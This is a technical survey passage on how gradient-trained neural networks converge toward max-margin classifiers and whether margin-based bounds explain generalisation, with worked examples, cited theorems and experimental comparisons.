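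Suppose Δ_k is positive and below a constant that depends on k. Then for any ε between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples, the classifier with the largest margin in variation norm has a test error of at most

C (S/Δ_k)^((k+3)/(2−ε)) / √n + √(ln B / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

Here C depends only on k and ε, and B grows only logarithmically with S and S/Δ_k. (The theorem as printed requires the separation in the sample to be at most Δ_k, but the proof needs it to be at least Δ_k, which holds automatically for this definition.)

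The first term is the complexity of the set of functions with variation norm at most 1, divided by a lower bound on the margin. This complexity is of order 1/√n. The second term is needed because the margin is not known in advance, and the third accounts for the chance that the training set is unrepresentative.

To bound the margin from below, Chizat and Bach construct a function that equals 2 on the positive examples and −2 on the negative ones, with slopes of at most 4/Δ_k. If a network of variation norm N approximates this function to within 1, its margin is at least 1. Dividing its output by N gives a network of norm 1 with a margin of at least 1/N. The closer the classes are, the steeper the function has to be and the larger N becomes. But the function varies in only k directions, so the neurons' weights can be zero in all the others, and the bound on N does not involve the input dimension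 d.

When only the output layer is trained, the theorem gives the same bound with k = d. Suppose d = 15 but the labels depend on two directions, and take ε close to 0. The exponent is then about 2.5 for the variation norm and 9 for the kernel norm. Halving the distance between the classes multiplies the bound's first term by about 5.7 for the variation norm and 512 for the kernel norm. Offsetting this takes 32 times as many examples for the variation norm and about 262,000 times as many for the kernel norm.

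These are upper bounds, so the comparison alone does not prove that kernel classifiers do worse. The theorem requires a gap between the classes, which excludes noisy labels near the boundary. The bound can still depend on the dimension through S, since the length of an input typically grows like √d. Chizat and Bach add that the 1/√n rate is not the best possible, because in some settings of this kind the test error can fall exponentially with n.

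### Experiments with 1,000 neurons

Chizat and Bach compared the two kinds of training on ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons. In the first two input coordinates, the data formed a three-by-three grid of discs, each with radius 1/8 and a gap of 1/8 to its neighbours. They labelled each disc at random. Any further coordinates were noise, uniform between −½ and ½.

With two-dimensional inputs, training both layers produced decision boundaries made of straight pieces. Training only the output layer produced smooth curves, as expected from the kernel norm. Further experiments used inputs with added noise coordinates, and varied the number of examples n with the dimension d fixed at 15, and d with n fixed at 256. Averaged over 20 runs, training both layers gave lower test error in high dimensions than training only the output layer.

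The labels depended on only two coordinates, which is the case where the theory predicts an advantage. However, the bound does not explain the measured errors. At d = 15, S/Δ_2 can be about 15.5, so with 256 examples and an exponent of 2.5 the first term is about 59C. The bound on the error rate therefore exceeds 1 unless C is below 0.017.

The length of training can affect which solution a network reaches. In another experiment, Chizat and Bach started a network from very large weights, with a standard deviation of 40, and used a small initial step size. The classifier first approached the max-margin solution of the neural tangent kernel, in which the neurons barely turn, and only later moved to the max-margin solution in variation norm. Moroshko and colleagues found the same kind of transition in diagonal linear networks, where it could take an infeasibly long time.

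### Later work on convergence

Recent theorems prove that limits are optimal for more kinds of networks, but most still assume that training converges. In *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models*, Petit, Poon and Peyré (2026) cover two-layer networks with GELU or SiLU activations, and a single softmax attention layer with infinitely many heads. Some of their results need extra non-degeneracy conditions. For each suboptimal limit, Petit, Poon and Peyré construct an escape region, a set of neuron weights in which the output weights would grow without bound if training approached that limit. The initial distribution covers the whole weight space, so some neurons start at weights that would lead them into this region. Their output weights would then grow without bound, which contradicts convergence to the suboptimal limit.

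This is the same idea as in Chizat and Bach's proof, without exact homogeneity. But the theorem concerns limits of the distribution before normalisation. With the logistic loss and data that the network can separate, the weights go to infinity and no such limit exists, so the theorem does not determine where the normalised distribution goes.

*Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies* (Chizat, Colombo and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence, with a rate, for infinitely wide ReLU networks trained with the square loss. The networks have positive output weights and learn a target function from inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. The proof requires the distribution of neurons to start close to one that represents the target, and both distributions must be smooth, symmetric and bounded away from zero.

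The squared error then falls at least as fast as a power of t. For ten-dimensional inputs and an initial density with k derivatives, that power is t^(−(k + 6)/5). Since k must be at least 5, the error falls at least as fast as t^(−2.2). In simulations with 800 neurons and two-dimensional inputs, training also converged from starting points that were not close to the target.

Their proof uses a Łojasiewicz inequality, as Ji and Telgarsky's does, but does not rely on definability. The inequality holds only for distributions that are smooth enough, so Chizat and colleagues show separately that the distribution stays smooth enough throughout training. A similar strategy for the logistic loss would face an obstacle, because a max-margin distribution may put all its mass in a few directions instead of spreading it smoothly over the sphere.

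### More than one hidden layer

All these arguments depend on writing the network as an average of neurons that share no weights. Bach and Chizat point out that this fails with a second hidden layer. In a three-layer network a·ReLU(B ReLU(Ux)), each first-layer neuron feeds every second-layer neuron and its contribution passes through another ReLU, so the output is no longer a sum of separate first-layer contributions. Each entry of B also belongs to a pair of neurons, so a distribution over individual neurons does not describe the network. The output is not linear in any such distribution, so the convex problem behind the optimality test no longer exists.

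Dividing by the width also weakens the signal passing through the network. If a hidden neuron averages n inputs with independent random signs, the inputs largely cancel and the average is of order 1/√n. This only makes the initial output small in a two-layer network, but it leaves the later layers of a deep network with almost no signal. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, report that earlier studies found global convergence for three layers, but that features and gradients vanish in networks with more than four layers.

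Chen and colleagues instead use the maximal update parametrisation, which scales the initial weights and learning rates so that the features in every layer keep changing at infinite width. They prove that, at any depth, the features of different training examples remain linearly independent during training. If training converges, the error on every example is then zero, so the limit is a global minimum. The activation must be twice differentiable, as SiLU and tanh are but ReLU is not.

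The result again assumes convergence, which is impossible under the logistic loss because that loss has no finite minimiser. The result therefore gives no information about the direction in which the weights grow or about the margin.

Another approach takes both width and depth to infinity. *Understanding the training of infinitely deep and wide ResNets* (2024) proves that for the square loss, gradient flows from nearby initial distributions stay close over any bounded period. This justifies approximating the infinite network by finite ones over such a period, but a result about margins would need a bound that holds as time goes to infinity. For large networks in general, the survey *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning* (2025) still describes global convergence as "poorly understood".

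## From margins to error on new data

When the direction of the weights converges, the network's predictions settle, but they need not be accurate. If we replace every training label with a coin flip, a large enough network can still fit the data, and under gradient flow its weights still converge in direction to a KKT point. The limiting classifier is wrong on half of all new examples, because nothing about an input predicts a coin flip. A proof that training generalises therefore has to use something that differs between real and random labels, usually the size of the margin.

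### Rademacher complexity and the margin bound

A large margin is evidence of low error only if the classifier comes from a limited class of functions. Rademacher complexity measures how limited a class is by how well it can fit noise. Draw a random sign ε_i, +1 or −1, for each training input, and find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with the signs. The complexity is

Rad = the average, over random signs, of the largest value of (ε_1 f(x_1) + … + ε_n f(x_n))/n.

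A class with only one function has complexity 0, because the random signs ε_i cancel on average. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the training inputs has complexity at least 1. For linear classifiers with ‖w‖ at most M and inputs of length at most B, the w that best matches the signs points along the sum of the vectors ε_i x_i. This sum of n vectors has length at most about B√n, so the complexity is at most MB/√n, however many weights there are.

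Now fix a class and a margin γ before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class that has q_i ≥ γ on all n training examples satisfies

error on new data ≤ 2 Rad/γ + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The random signs come from comparing the training set with a fresh sample of the same size. Swapping an example between the two samples flips the sign of its contribution to the difference in error. Both samples come from the same distribution, so random swaps change nothing on average, and a class that fits random signs badly cannot do much better on one sample than on the other. The division by γ appears because the proof replaces the error count, which jumps at q = 0, with a ramp of steepness 1/γ that falls from 1 at q = 0 to 0 at q = γ.

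### The complexity of deep ReLU networks

Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, bound the complexity of networks whose layers have limited Frobenius norms. (The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.) If P is the product of the limits for the L layers, then

Rad ≤ (√(2 ln 2 · L) + 1) B P/√n.

The width of the network does not appear in the bound. Earlier proofs had a factor of 2^L in place of the bracket. For five layers, that factor is 32, while the bracket is 3.6. The 2^L arose because those proofs removed the layers one at a time, and each removal multiplied the bound by the norm of that layer's matrix and by another 2 to remove the ReLU.

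Golowich and colleagues remove the layers in the same way, but inside an exponential. For any λ > 0, n·Rad is at most 1/λ times the logarithm of the average of the largest value of e^(λ(ε_1 f(x_1) + … + ε_n f(x_n))). Each factor of 2 now multiplies the quantity inside the logarithm, so L layers add only L ln 2/λ to the bound. The bound also includes the term λnB²P²/2, which grows with λ. Choosing λ to minimise the sum of these two terms gives √(2 ln 2 · L) · BP√n, and dividing this by n gives the main term of the theorem.

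A bound that uses only the layers' Frobenius norms provably cannot avoid their product, because the class can have complexity of order BP/√n and such a bound cannot do much better than that. Another version of the bound does not depend on depth, but it shrinks only like n^(−1/4). With 50,000 examples, it is typically tighter only for networks with more than a couple of hundred layers.

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use the spectral norm (the largest stretch factor) instead. Their bound replaces P with the product of the spectral norms times

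(b_1^(2/3) + … + b_L^(2/3))^(3/2),

where b_j is the sum of the lengths of the rows of layer j's matrix, divided by its spectral norm. They call the result the spectral complexity. It can be much smaller than P in deep networks. Take a network made of ten separate chains of neurons, one for each of ten perpendicular inputs of length 1, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. With five layers, P is 316 and the spectral complexity is 274. With ten layers they are 100,000 and about 880.

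Later bounds, including those in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026), still divide a complexity by a margin. *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) needs a limit on the Frobenius norm only for the first layer, and limits on spectral norms for the rest. But that result builds on a simpler case in which the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the square of the norm limit divided by the target accuracy.

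### What the normalised margin implies

The convergence theorems concern the normalised margin g = min q_i/ρ^L, where ρ is the norm of all the weights together. To connect this margin with the bound of Golowich and colleagues, we divide each layer of the trained network by its Frobenius norm. Every layer then has norm 1, so the network belongs to a class that does not depend on the data, and its margin is min q_i/P, where P is now the product of the layers' original norms.

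The squared layer norms add up to ρ². A product of L numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so P² ≤ (ρ²/L)^L, and

P ≤ ρ^L/L^(L/2).

The margin of the rescaled network is therefore at least g L^(L/2). Define

k = g L^(L/2)/B.

Since ReLU never lengthens a vector and a matrix lengthens it by at most its Frobenius norm, no output exceeds BP in size. So k lies between 0 and 1 for any network that has fitted the data. The margin bound becomes

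error on new data ≤ 2(√(2 ln 2 · L) + 1)/(k√n) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

This version assumes that k is at least some value chosen in advance. Using the value of k measured after training multiplies the first term by at most a further factor of 2 and adds a small term that grows like √(ln ln(1/k)/n).

Replacing P with ρ^L/L^(L/2) loses little, at least under gradient flow. Vardi notes that the layer norms balance in fully connected networks with homogeneous activations, as they do in linear networks, so the inequality approaches equality as the weights grow.

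Up to constants, the first term of the bound is √(L/n)/k. With L = 5 layers and n = 50,000 examples, √(L/n) is 0.01, so k must be well above 0.01 for the bound to be informative. With the constants included, the first term is 0.0325/k, which is below 1 when k exceeds 0.0325 and below 0.1 when k exceeds 0.325.

The network of ten chains shows how hard this is. Suppose all 50,000 training examples are copies of the ten perpendicular inputs, five of which carry each label. With five layers, k is 1/316, or 0.003, and the first term is about 10. A different network merges the inputs with the same label in its first layer, leaving two chains. Once its layers have equal norms, k is 0.079 and the first term is 0.41. Neither network makes any errors on this distribution, so the larger margin improves only the guarantee, and even 0.41 is a poor guarantee for such an easy problem.

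Lyu and Li's MNIST experiment gives a rough idea of k in practice, although their network was convolutional and had ten outputs. Their normalised margin equals k if the images have length 1, but MNIST images are usually longer, which makes k smaller. Using the normalised margin as k, with four layers and 60,000 examples, the first term falls from about 485 at epoch 38 to about 23 at the end of training, when the margin is 0.00118. The test error was below 1% at both times.

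### Why no general theorem makes k large

Under gradient flow, the final normalised margin k is at least the smoothed margin ln(1/R)/ρ^L at the start of the late phase, but this lower bound can be tiny. Suppose a five-layer network enters the late phase with a total loss R of ½ and a norm ρ of 10 in every layer, and the inputs have length 1. Then k is only guaranteed to be at least ln 2/10^5, or about 0.000007, which makes the first term of the error bound about 4,700.

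No general theorem gives a better lower bound on the k that training reaches. Bartlett and colleagues pointed out this gap in 2017. Their theorem covers networks with large margins, but they had no proof that stochastic gradient descent finds such networks. The later theorems on KKT points do not close the gap, because a KKT point can have a margin far below the best possible margin.

Random labels show that a better lower bound must depend on the data. If each label is set by a fair coin flip, every classifier has an error of ½ on new examples. With δ = 0.01, the margin bound then implies that, with probability at least 99%, no five-layer ReLU network of any width fits 50,000 such labels with k above about 0.07, even if training maximises the margin perfectly. A theorem that guarantees a large k must therefore assume something about how the labels depend on the inputs. Chizat and Bach did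 this for two-layer networks by assuming a gap between the classes.

### The argument that margin maximisation explains generalisation

A group that includes Tomaso Poggio of MIT has argued that gradient descent controls complexity without explicit regularisation. *Theory III* (Banburski, Liao and colleagues, 2019) starts from a margin bound of the kind above. Because a ReLU network is homogeneous, it can be written as the product of its layer norms times the same network with normalised layers. For training sets that the network can fit perfectly, the best guarantee then comes from the normalised network with the largest margin.

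The paper argues that the exponential loss leads to the same network. When the norm product P is large, the examples with the smallest margin dominate the loss, so the normalised weights that minimise it as P goes to infinity are those with the largest margin. Training methods that hold each layer's norm fixed while maximising the margin therefore optimise the bound. The paper includes among these methods weight normalisation and batch normalisation, two common ways of rescaling weights or activations during training. It also argues that ordinary gradient descent has similar dynamics and the same critical points, and concludes that this hidden control of complexity is probably why overparametrised networks generalise.

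The argument explains why the margin matters, but it has two gaps. First, its theorem is about the global minimiser of the loss for each large norm, whereas gradient flow may approach any of the critical points, including ones with poor margins. Second, the smallest possible value of a bound can still be above 1. The same argument applies to a network trained on coin-flip labels, where gradient descent optimises the bound just as well but the test error is ½.

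Vardi more cautiously suggests that combining margin bounds with results on implicit bias might establish generalisation, but he treats convergence to a KKT point only as evidence of some bias towards large margins. He also points out that many different weight vectors can represent the same function, so a small weight norm need not correspond to a simple property of the function.

Ohad Shamir proved that, for linear classifiers, gradient descent guarantees good generalisation long before the weight direction is close to its limit, because the margin is already large enough on a large enough share of the training set. A few examples with small margins do little harm, because we can count them as errors in a margin bound and use a larger γ for the rest. No comparable result covers deep networks in general.

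### Bounds that get worse with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, raised a more basic objection. They trained five-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 neurons per layer on different numbers of MNIST images, using batches of a single image and stopping when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training images n increased, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68.

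With 16 times as much data, the test error fell to about 30% of what it had been, while the bounds became more than six times larger. Bounds of this type are proportional to the complexity divided by γ√n, and γ was fixed at 10, so the complexity must have grown at least as fast as n^1.18. The product of the spectral norms alone grew roughly in proportion to n.

Training of these networks stopped at a fixed margin, so the experiment does not test the limiting direction. The bounds also behaved better with larger batches. But the trend is still a serious problem for attempts to explain generalisation by measuring norms and margins at the end of ordinary training.

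Nagarajan and Kolter attribute the weakness of these bounds to the method of proof. The bounds rely on uniform convergence, which requires the gap between training and test error to be small for all functions in a class at once. They construct a problem in which this approach fails even when the class is restricted to the functions that training returns.

Each input has two parts. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise has D independent Gaussian coordinates, each with variance 32/D, where D is much larger than n. One gradient step from zero, with step size 1, on the sum of the values y f(x) produces the weights

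w = y_1 x_1 + … + y_n x_n.

The signal contributes 4 to q on any example. The noise contributes about 32 more on a training example, because w contains that example's own noise. On a new example, the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation about 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000 times n, this standard deviation is about 1, so the signal is almost always larger than the noise and the test error is close to zero.

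If we flip the sign of the noise in every training example and keep the labels, q becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every altered example wrong. But the altered data set is exactly as likely as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

Uniform convergence lets us exclude a small fraction of possible training sets, at most a quarter in the theorem, but we must exclude the same sets for every classifier. The original set or its altered partner is excluded in at most half of all cases, so there is some original set for which neither is excluded. The classifier trained on that set has almost no test error but gets every example in the partner wrong. The gap between the two errors is close to 1, so any uniform convergence bound must be close to 1 too.

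Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 neurons, trained to separate points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The test error fell like n^(−0.5) as the number of training points n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000. Moving each training point to the other sphere and switching its label produced a data set that the network got completely wrong. They conjecture that deep networks learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny irregularities around the training points. These irregularities rarely affect new examples, but they prevent uniform convergence.

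### How far the objection reaches

Nagarajan and Kolter note that their theorem concerns bounds on the gap between training and test error in both directions. It would not cover a bound that only prevented the test error from being much higher than the training error, though they know of no easy way to prove one with existing tools. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes weight decay or another explicit penalty.

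In classification, a problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that this does not show that uniform convergence bounds can explain generalisation in deep learning, because learnability is a requirement on all distributions, whereas the question about deep learning is why one algorithm does well on one distribution.

The linear example also shows that the objection is not an argument against margin maximisation. The average normalised margin of any classifier on these data is at most ‖y_1 x_1 + … + y_n x_n‖/n, or about 6/√n, and w attains roughly this value on every example. So w is nearly the max-margin classifier, and it also generalises very well. But a classifier that uses only the noise part of w has a normalised margin of about 5.7/√n and an error of ½ on new data. A guarantee that requires the margin to exceed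 some threshold must therefore set it in the narrow range between these two values, where the standard bounds are vacuous.

The title of a later paper, *Max-margin works while large margin fails*, fits this example. *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) cites it. Explaining generalisation this way in deep networks would require training to get very close to the largest margin. The theorems about KKT points do not show that it does, and a proof would also need a separate argument that the max-margin classifier itself does well on new data.

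### Do normalised margins predict test error?

A bound that is far too large could still rank networks correctly. Bartlett and colleagues found some evidence of this in an AlexNet trained without regularisation. The raw margins on CIFAR-10 looked similar whether the labels were real or random, but after division by the spectral complexity and a factor for the size of the inputs, they were clearly smaller for random labels. The normalised margins were larger on MNIST, which is easier than CIFAR-10. The normalised margins also settled during training while the weights kept growing, in line with the later convergence theorems.

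These comparisons involve tasks of very different difficulty. A more demanding test is to train many networks on the same data with different settings and check whether the measure predicts which ones generalise better. In 2020 Jiang and colleagues tested about 40 measures this way, and many of the traditional norm-based ones did poorly. Dziugaite and colleagues then showed that a measure's apparent reliability can depend heavily on which settings vary.

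Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, repeated the exercise on CIFAR-10 with three convolutional architectures. They varied one setting at a time, such as the learning rate or weight decay, and checked whether a larger value of each measure went with a larger gap between training and test accuracy. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 no relationship and −1 perfect disagreement. The table gives average scores for ten measures based on norms and margins and twelve based on sharpness, which is how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly.

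| Architecture | Norm and margin measures | Sharpness measures |
|---|---|---|
| Three-layer convolutional network | −0.055 | 0.054 |
| ResNetV2-32 | 0.070 | 0.126 |
| Network in Network | −0.048 | −0.016 |

Without ties, a score of 0.070 corresponds to ordering 53.5% of pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. The averages combine scores that differ. Across the architectures, the product of the spectral norms scored 0.29 when the weight decay varied and −0.17 when the learning rate varied. The family also includes plain norms and distances from the starting weights, so its poor average does not rule out a useful normalised margin, though it gives little reason to expect one.

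Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, tested a measure closer to the theory, the path norm divided by the margin. The path norm combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output, and it stays the same when a factor is moved from one layer to the next. They trained a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, small images of clothing, and changed only the optimiser or learning rate. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was around 0.1 and rose and fell as the training set grew. At 0.001, it started between 10^5 and 10^6 and dropped by four orders of magnitude. Dividing by the margin did not remove these differences, and the test error barely changed.

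The measure was also unstable after the network reached perfect training accuracy. At a learning rate of 0.01, it drifted downwards under stochastic gradient descent with momentum and upwards under Adam. Part of the reason may be that a standard ResNet-50 falls outside the theory of homogeneous networks. It has normalisation layers, so scaling up an inner layer can change the norm without changing the output. Homogeneous networks avoid that problem, but in Lyu and Li's experiment the normalised margin kept growing with no gain in test accuracy.

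The bound that did best in Zhang and Louis's comparison uses the probability p that a network with random weights fits the whole training set, rather than a margin. If p is e^(−1,000) for 10,000 examples, the bound on the test error is about 10%. On binary versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, the bound ranked the data sets correctly by difficulty and tracked how the error fell with more data. Zhang and Louis estimate p from an infinitely wide network with random weights, which leaves out feature learning. The bound applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the training data, so it has the same value for the direction that gradient descent approaches as for any other direction that fits the data.

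## Data for which the limit and its test error are known

General margin bounds must hold for every distribution that could have produced the training data, which is one reason they are so weak for deep networks. The alternative is to assume a particular distribution, work out which direction gradient flow approaches when trained on data from it, and calculate the test error of the resulting classifier. Each result holds only for the assumed distribution. Most of the known cases concern two-layer networks.

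### Noisy labels and nearly perpendicular inputs

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions* that a network can fit wrong labels and still classify new data about as well as possible. They study two-layer leaky-ReLU networks of any width m. The activation φ(z) equals z for positive z and κz for negative z, with κ between 0 and 1. Training changes only the input weights u_j. Half of the output weights a_j stay fixed at 1/√m and the other half at −1/√m.

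The theorem requires nearly perpendicular training inputs. If all n inputs have the same length, their squared length must be at least pn times the largest inner product between two of them, with p at least 3/κ³. Every KKT direction then has a linear decision boundary. The predicted label is the sign of z·x, where

z = s_1 y_1 x_1 + … + s_n y_n x_n

and the positive coefficients s_i are all of similar size. Gradient flow converges to such a direction from any starting weights.

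Exactly perpendicular inputs show why. The KKT equation makes u_j equal to a_j times the sum of the vectors λ_i y_i φ'_ij x_i, where φ'_ij is the slope of neuron j on example i. The inner product u_j·x_i then has the sign of a_j y_i. A neuron with a positive output weight therefore has slope 1 on the positive examples and slope κ on the negative ones, and a neuron with a negative output weight has the reverse. Let S_+ be the sum of λ_i x_i over the positive examples and S_− the same sum over the negative ones. Up to a common factor, the input weights are S_+ − κS_− for every neuron with a positive output weight and S_− − κS_+ for every other neuron. Since φ is increasing, the output is positive exactly when

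(S_+ − κS_−)·x > (S_− − κS_+)·x,

which simplifies to (S_+ − S_−)·x > 0. The margin constraints give λ_i = 2/((1 + κ²)‖x_i‖²), so for inputs of equal length z is proportional to the plain sum of the vectors y_i x_i.

To explain why this sum generalises, Frei and colleagues consider two opposite clusters. Each input is μ or −μ, depending on its true label, plus standard Gaussian noise in d dimensions. Suppose ten of 100 training examples are mislabelled, d = 100 million and ‖μ‖ = 100. The sum is then 80μ plus the noise from all the examples.

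- On a training example, the example's own noise contributes about 100 million to q_i, while 80μ contributes 800,000 or −800,000. The classifier therefore fits every label, including the wrong ones.
- On a new example, the accumulated noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation of about 100,000. The 800,000 from 80μ is eight times larger, so the classifier almost always predicts the true label.

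If a tenth of the test labels are also wrong at random, the test error is about 10%, which no classifier can beat. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example works the same way, but with correct labels. A direct calculation can explain its low test error, which uniform convergence could not.

The theorems cover, for example, Gaussian inputs whose label is the sign of the first coordinate, flipped with probability η. The first coordinate has variance d^ρ, with ρ between ½ and 1, and the others have variance 1. The test error exceeds η by at most about d^(½−ρ), ignoring logarithms. However, d must be at least of order n^(1/(1−ρ)), which is about 10^12 for ρ = ¾ and n = 1,000 examples. η must also be at most 0.49κ², but this restriction may come from the method of proof, since the coefficients in the perpendicular case are equal for any κ.

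### Symmetric data

Lyu and colleagues also found that, on separable, symmetric data, training from small random weights usually reaches the global optimum, which is the max-margin linear classifier. Adding the mirror image of each example does not change the linear max-margin problem, so the margin bound for linear classifiers applies, with n as the number of original examples.

The best network is linear because any network can be replaced by a linear one that does at least as well. Replacing each leaky-ReLU neuron (a, u) with two neurons, (a, u)/√2 and (−a, −u)/√2, keeps the norm the same, and the new network is linear because φ(z) − φ(−z) = (1 + κ)z. On each example, its q is the average of the old values at x and −x, so the smallest q cannot fall.

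Even when the three points that Lyu and colleagues add to the data cause training to converge to a suboptimal normalised margin, the limit's decision boundary is still the max-margin linear separator of the original data. A network with a poor normalised margin can therefore still classify well.

### Modular addition

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) finds the exact max-margin network for computing the remainder of a + b on division by a prime p. Each neuron adds (u_a + v_b)² w_c to the score of answer c, so the network is homogeneous of order 3. The norm in the margin problem is the cube root of the sum of the cubed neuron norms. Splitting a neuron into smaller copies that together compute the same function leaves this norm unchanged.

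If the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, the largest margin is √(2/27)/(√p (p − 1)), or about 0.00046 for p = 71. In every network that attains it, each neuron is a set of waves with a single frequency k:

- u_a is proportional to cos(θ_u + 2πka/p).
- v_b is proportional to cos(θ_v + 2πkb/p).
- w_c is proportional to cos(θ_w + 2πkc/p), with θ_w = θ_u + θ_v.

Every frequency k from 1 to (p − 1)/2 also appears in the network. Multiplying the waves of frequency k produces a term cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is largest when c is the right answer. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found the same kind of waves inside a small trained transformer.

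The proof first replaces the smallest margin with an average over all p² input pairs, comparing the right answer's score with the mean score of the wrong ones. Each neuron adds separately to this average, in proportion to a sum over frequencies of products of three Fourier coefficients, one each from u, v and w. The norm limits the sum of the squares of these coefficients. A neuron contributes most when it uses a single frequency, because splitting the sum of squares equally between two would reduce its contribution by a factor of √2. Morwani and colleagues then combine such neurons so that all input pairs have the same margin. The smallest margin then equals the largest possible average, so no network within the norm limit can have a larger one.

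The theorem describes which features a max-margin network uses. It is not a result about generalisation, because the training set already contains every possible input, and it does not identify a limit of gradient flow. It is linked to training by another theorem, which shows that as a penalty on the norm tends to zero, the margin of the global minimisers of the penalised loss approaches the largest possible. In experiments with a small penalty on the same norm, gradient descent approached the predicted margin, and nearly every neuron used a single frequency. In ReLU networks with an ordinary Euclidean penalty, typically about 90% of a neuron's Fourier power was at one frequency.

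### Classes with no gap between them

*Directional Convergence Analysis under Spherically Symmetric Distribution* (Lin and Zhang, 2021) studies inputs drawn from a spherically symmetric distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, and labelled by the sign of v·x for a fixed unit vector v. Training minimises the logistic loss averaged over the whole distribution rather than over a finite sample. Finite separable data always allow some positive margin, but here both classes come arbitrarily close to the boundary, so no positive margin is possible and the late-phase theorems do not apply.

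The direction of a linear classifier w·x still converges, and much faster than on finite data. Let β be the angle between w and v. By symmetry, the test error is exactly β/π. Under gradient flow,

dβ/dt = −c sin β/(π‖w‖),

where c is the average length of an input's projection onto a plane.

The part of the gradient that turns w does not fade as the norm of w grows. This follows from pairing each input with its reflection in the current decision boundary. If the two have the same label, their weights in the gradient always add up to 1, and if their labels differ, their contributions perpendicular to w cancel. On finite separable data, by contrast, every example eventually has a large q, so the whole gradient fades.

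Since ‖w‖² grows by at most 0.6 per unit of time, β shrinks at least as fast as e^(−b√t) for some constant b. With Gaussian inputs and a starting vector of length 0.1 at right angles to v, the test error is below 0.003% at t = 100. The two-point example in the first section took until t was about 10^30 to get within 0.01 of the limit. The result therefore shows that slow convergence is not inherent in the logistic loss. It does not explain generalisation from a finite sample, because unlimited data rule out overfitting.

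Lin and Zhang also obtain rates for deeper linear networks and for a network of two ReLU neurons with fixed output weights of opposite sign. For the ReLU network, their guarantee covers only half of the possible starting weights.

### Accurate limits that are easy to fool

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that the limit can have low test error even when small changes to the input can alter its predictions. Their data form k Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular. They train both layers of a two-layer ReLU network with biases in its first layer.

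If the number of examples n is at least k(ln d)², where k is the number of clusters and d is the dimension, then with high probability every KKT point has a test error below any chosen ε, provided d is large enough. This holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as gradient flow fits the data. The number of examples can far exceed the dimension, which the theorem on noisy labels does not allow. No method could succeed with fewer examples, apart from the logarithmic factor, because it has to see each cluster at least once.

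Frei and colleagues again write each neuron's input weights as a combination of training inputs. A new input has a large inner product only with examples from its own cluster. They show that all clusters have total coefficients of similar size, so the contribution of the input's own cluster outweighs the others.

The same property makes the network fragile. It responds to all k clusters at once, so many small changes can add up. If each class contains a fixed share of the clusters, a change of length at most a constant times √(d/k) flips the prediction on nearly all inputs. The same vector works for every KKT point, with its sign depending on the label. A different ReLU network withstands changes of length √d/8. It has one neuron for each cluster, with a negative bias that keeps the neuron off outside that cluster. A nearest-neighbour classifier is similarly robust when the clusters are tight.

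Comparing weight norms suggests why training does not find the robust network. In a simplified example without noise within clusters, the 100 cluster centres are exactly perpendicular and have length 1, and half of them are positive. One neuron per class is enough if it points along the average of that class's 50 centres. An output of magnitude 1 at each centre then requires a squared norm of 2√50 per class, for a total of about 28. Changing an input by a length of 0.1 can flip this network's prediction. With one neuron per cluster and biases that switch each neuron on halfway to its centre, a flip requires a change of length 0.71, but the squared norm is about 447. The fragile network therefore has a normalised margin about 16 times larger, although its decision boundary is much closer to the inputs.

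Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, respond by changing the activation. They replace ReLU(u·x) with

ReLU(u·x)^p/‖u‖^(p−1),

which keeps the two-layer network homogeneous of order 2 but penalises a large angle between u and x. The same counting shows the effect for one class of 50 perpendicular clusters, without biases.

| p | Squared norm with one shared neuron | Squared norm with one neuron per cluster |
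|---|---|---|
| 1 (ReLU) | 14 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 707 | 100 |

For p of 3 or more, separate neurons have a smaller weight norm. For clustered data with little noise, Min and Vidal prove that a classifier with one such neuron per cluster withstands changes of length nearly √2/2 when p is 2 or more. The classifier with one shared ReLU neuron per class fails under changes of length about 1/√K, where K is the number of clusters.

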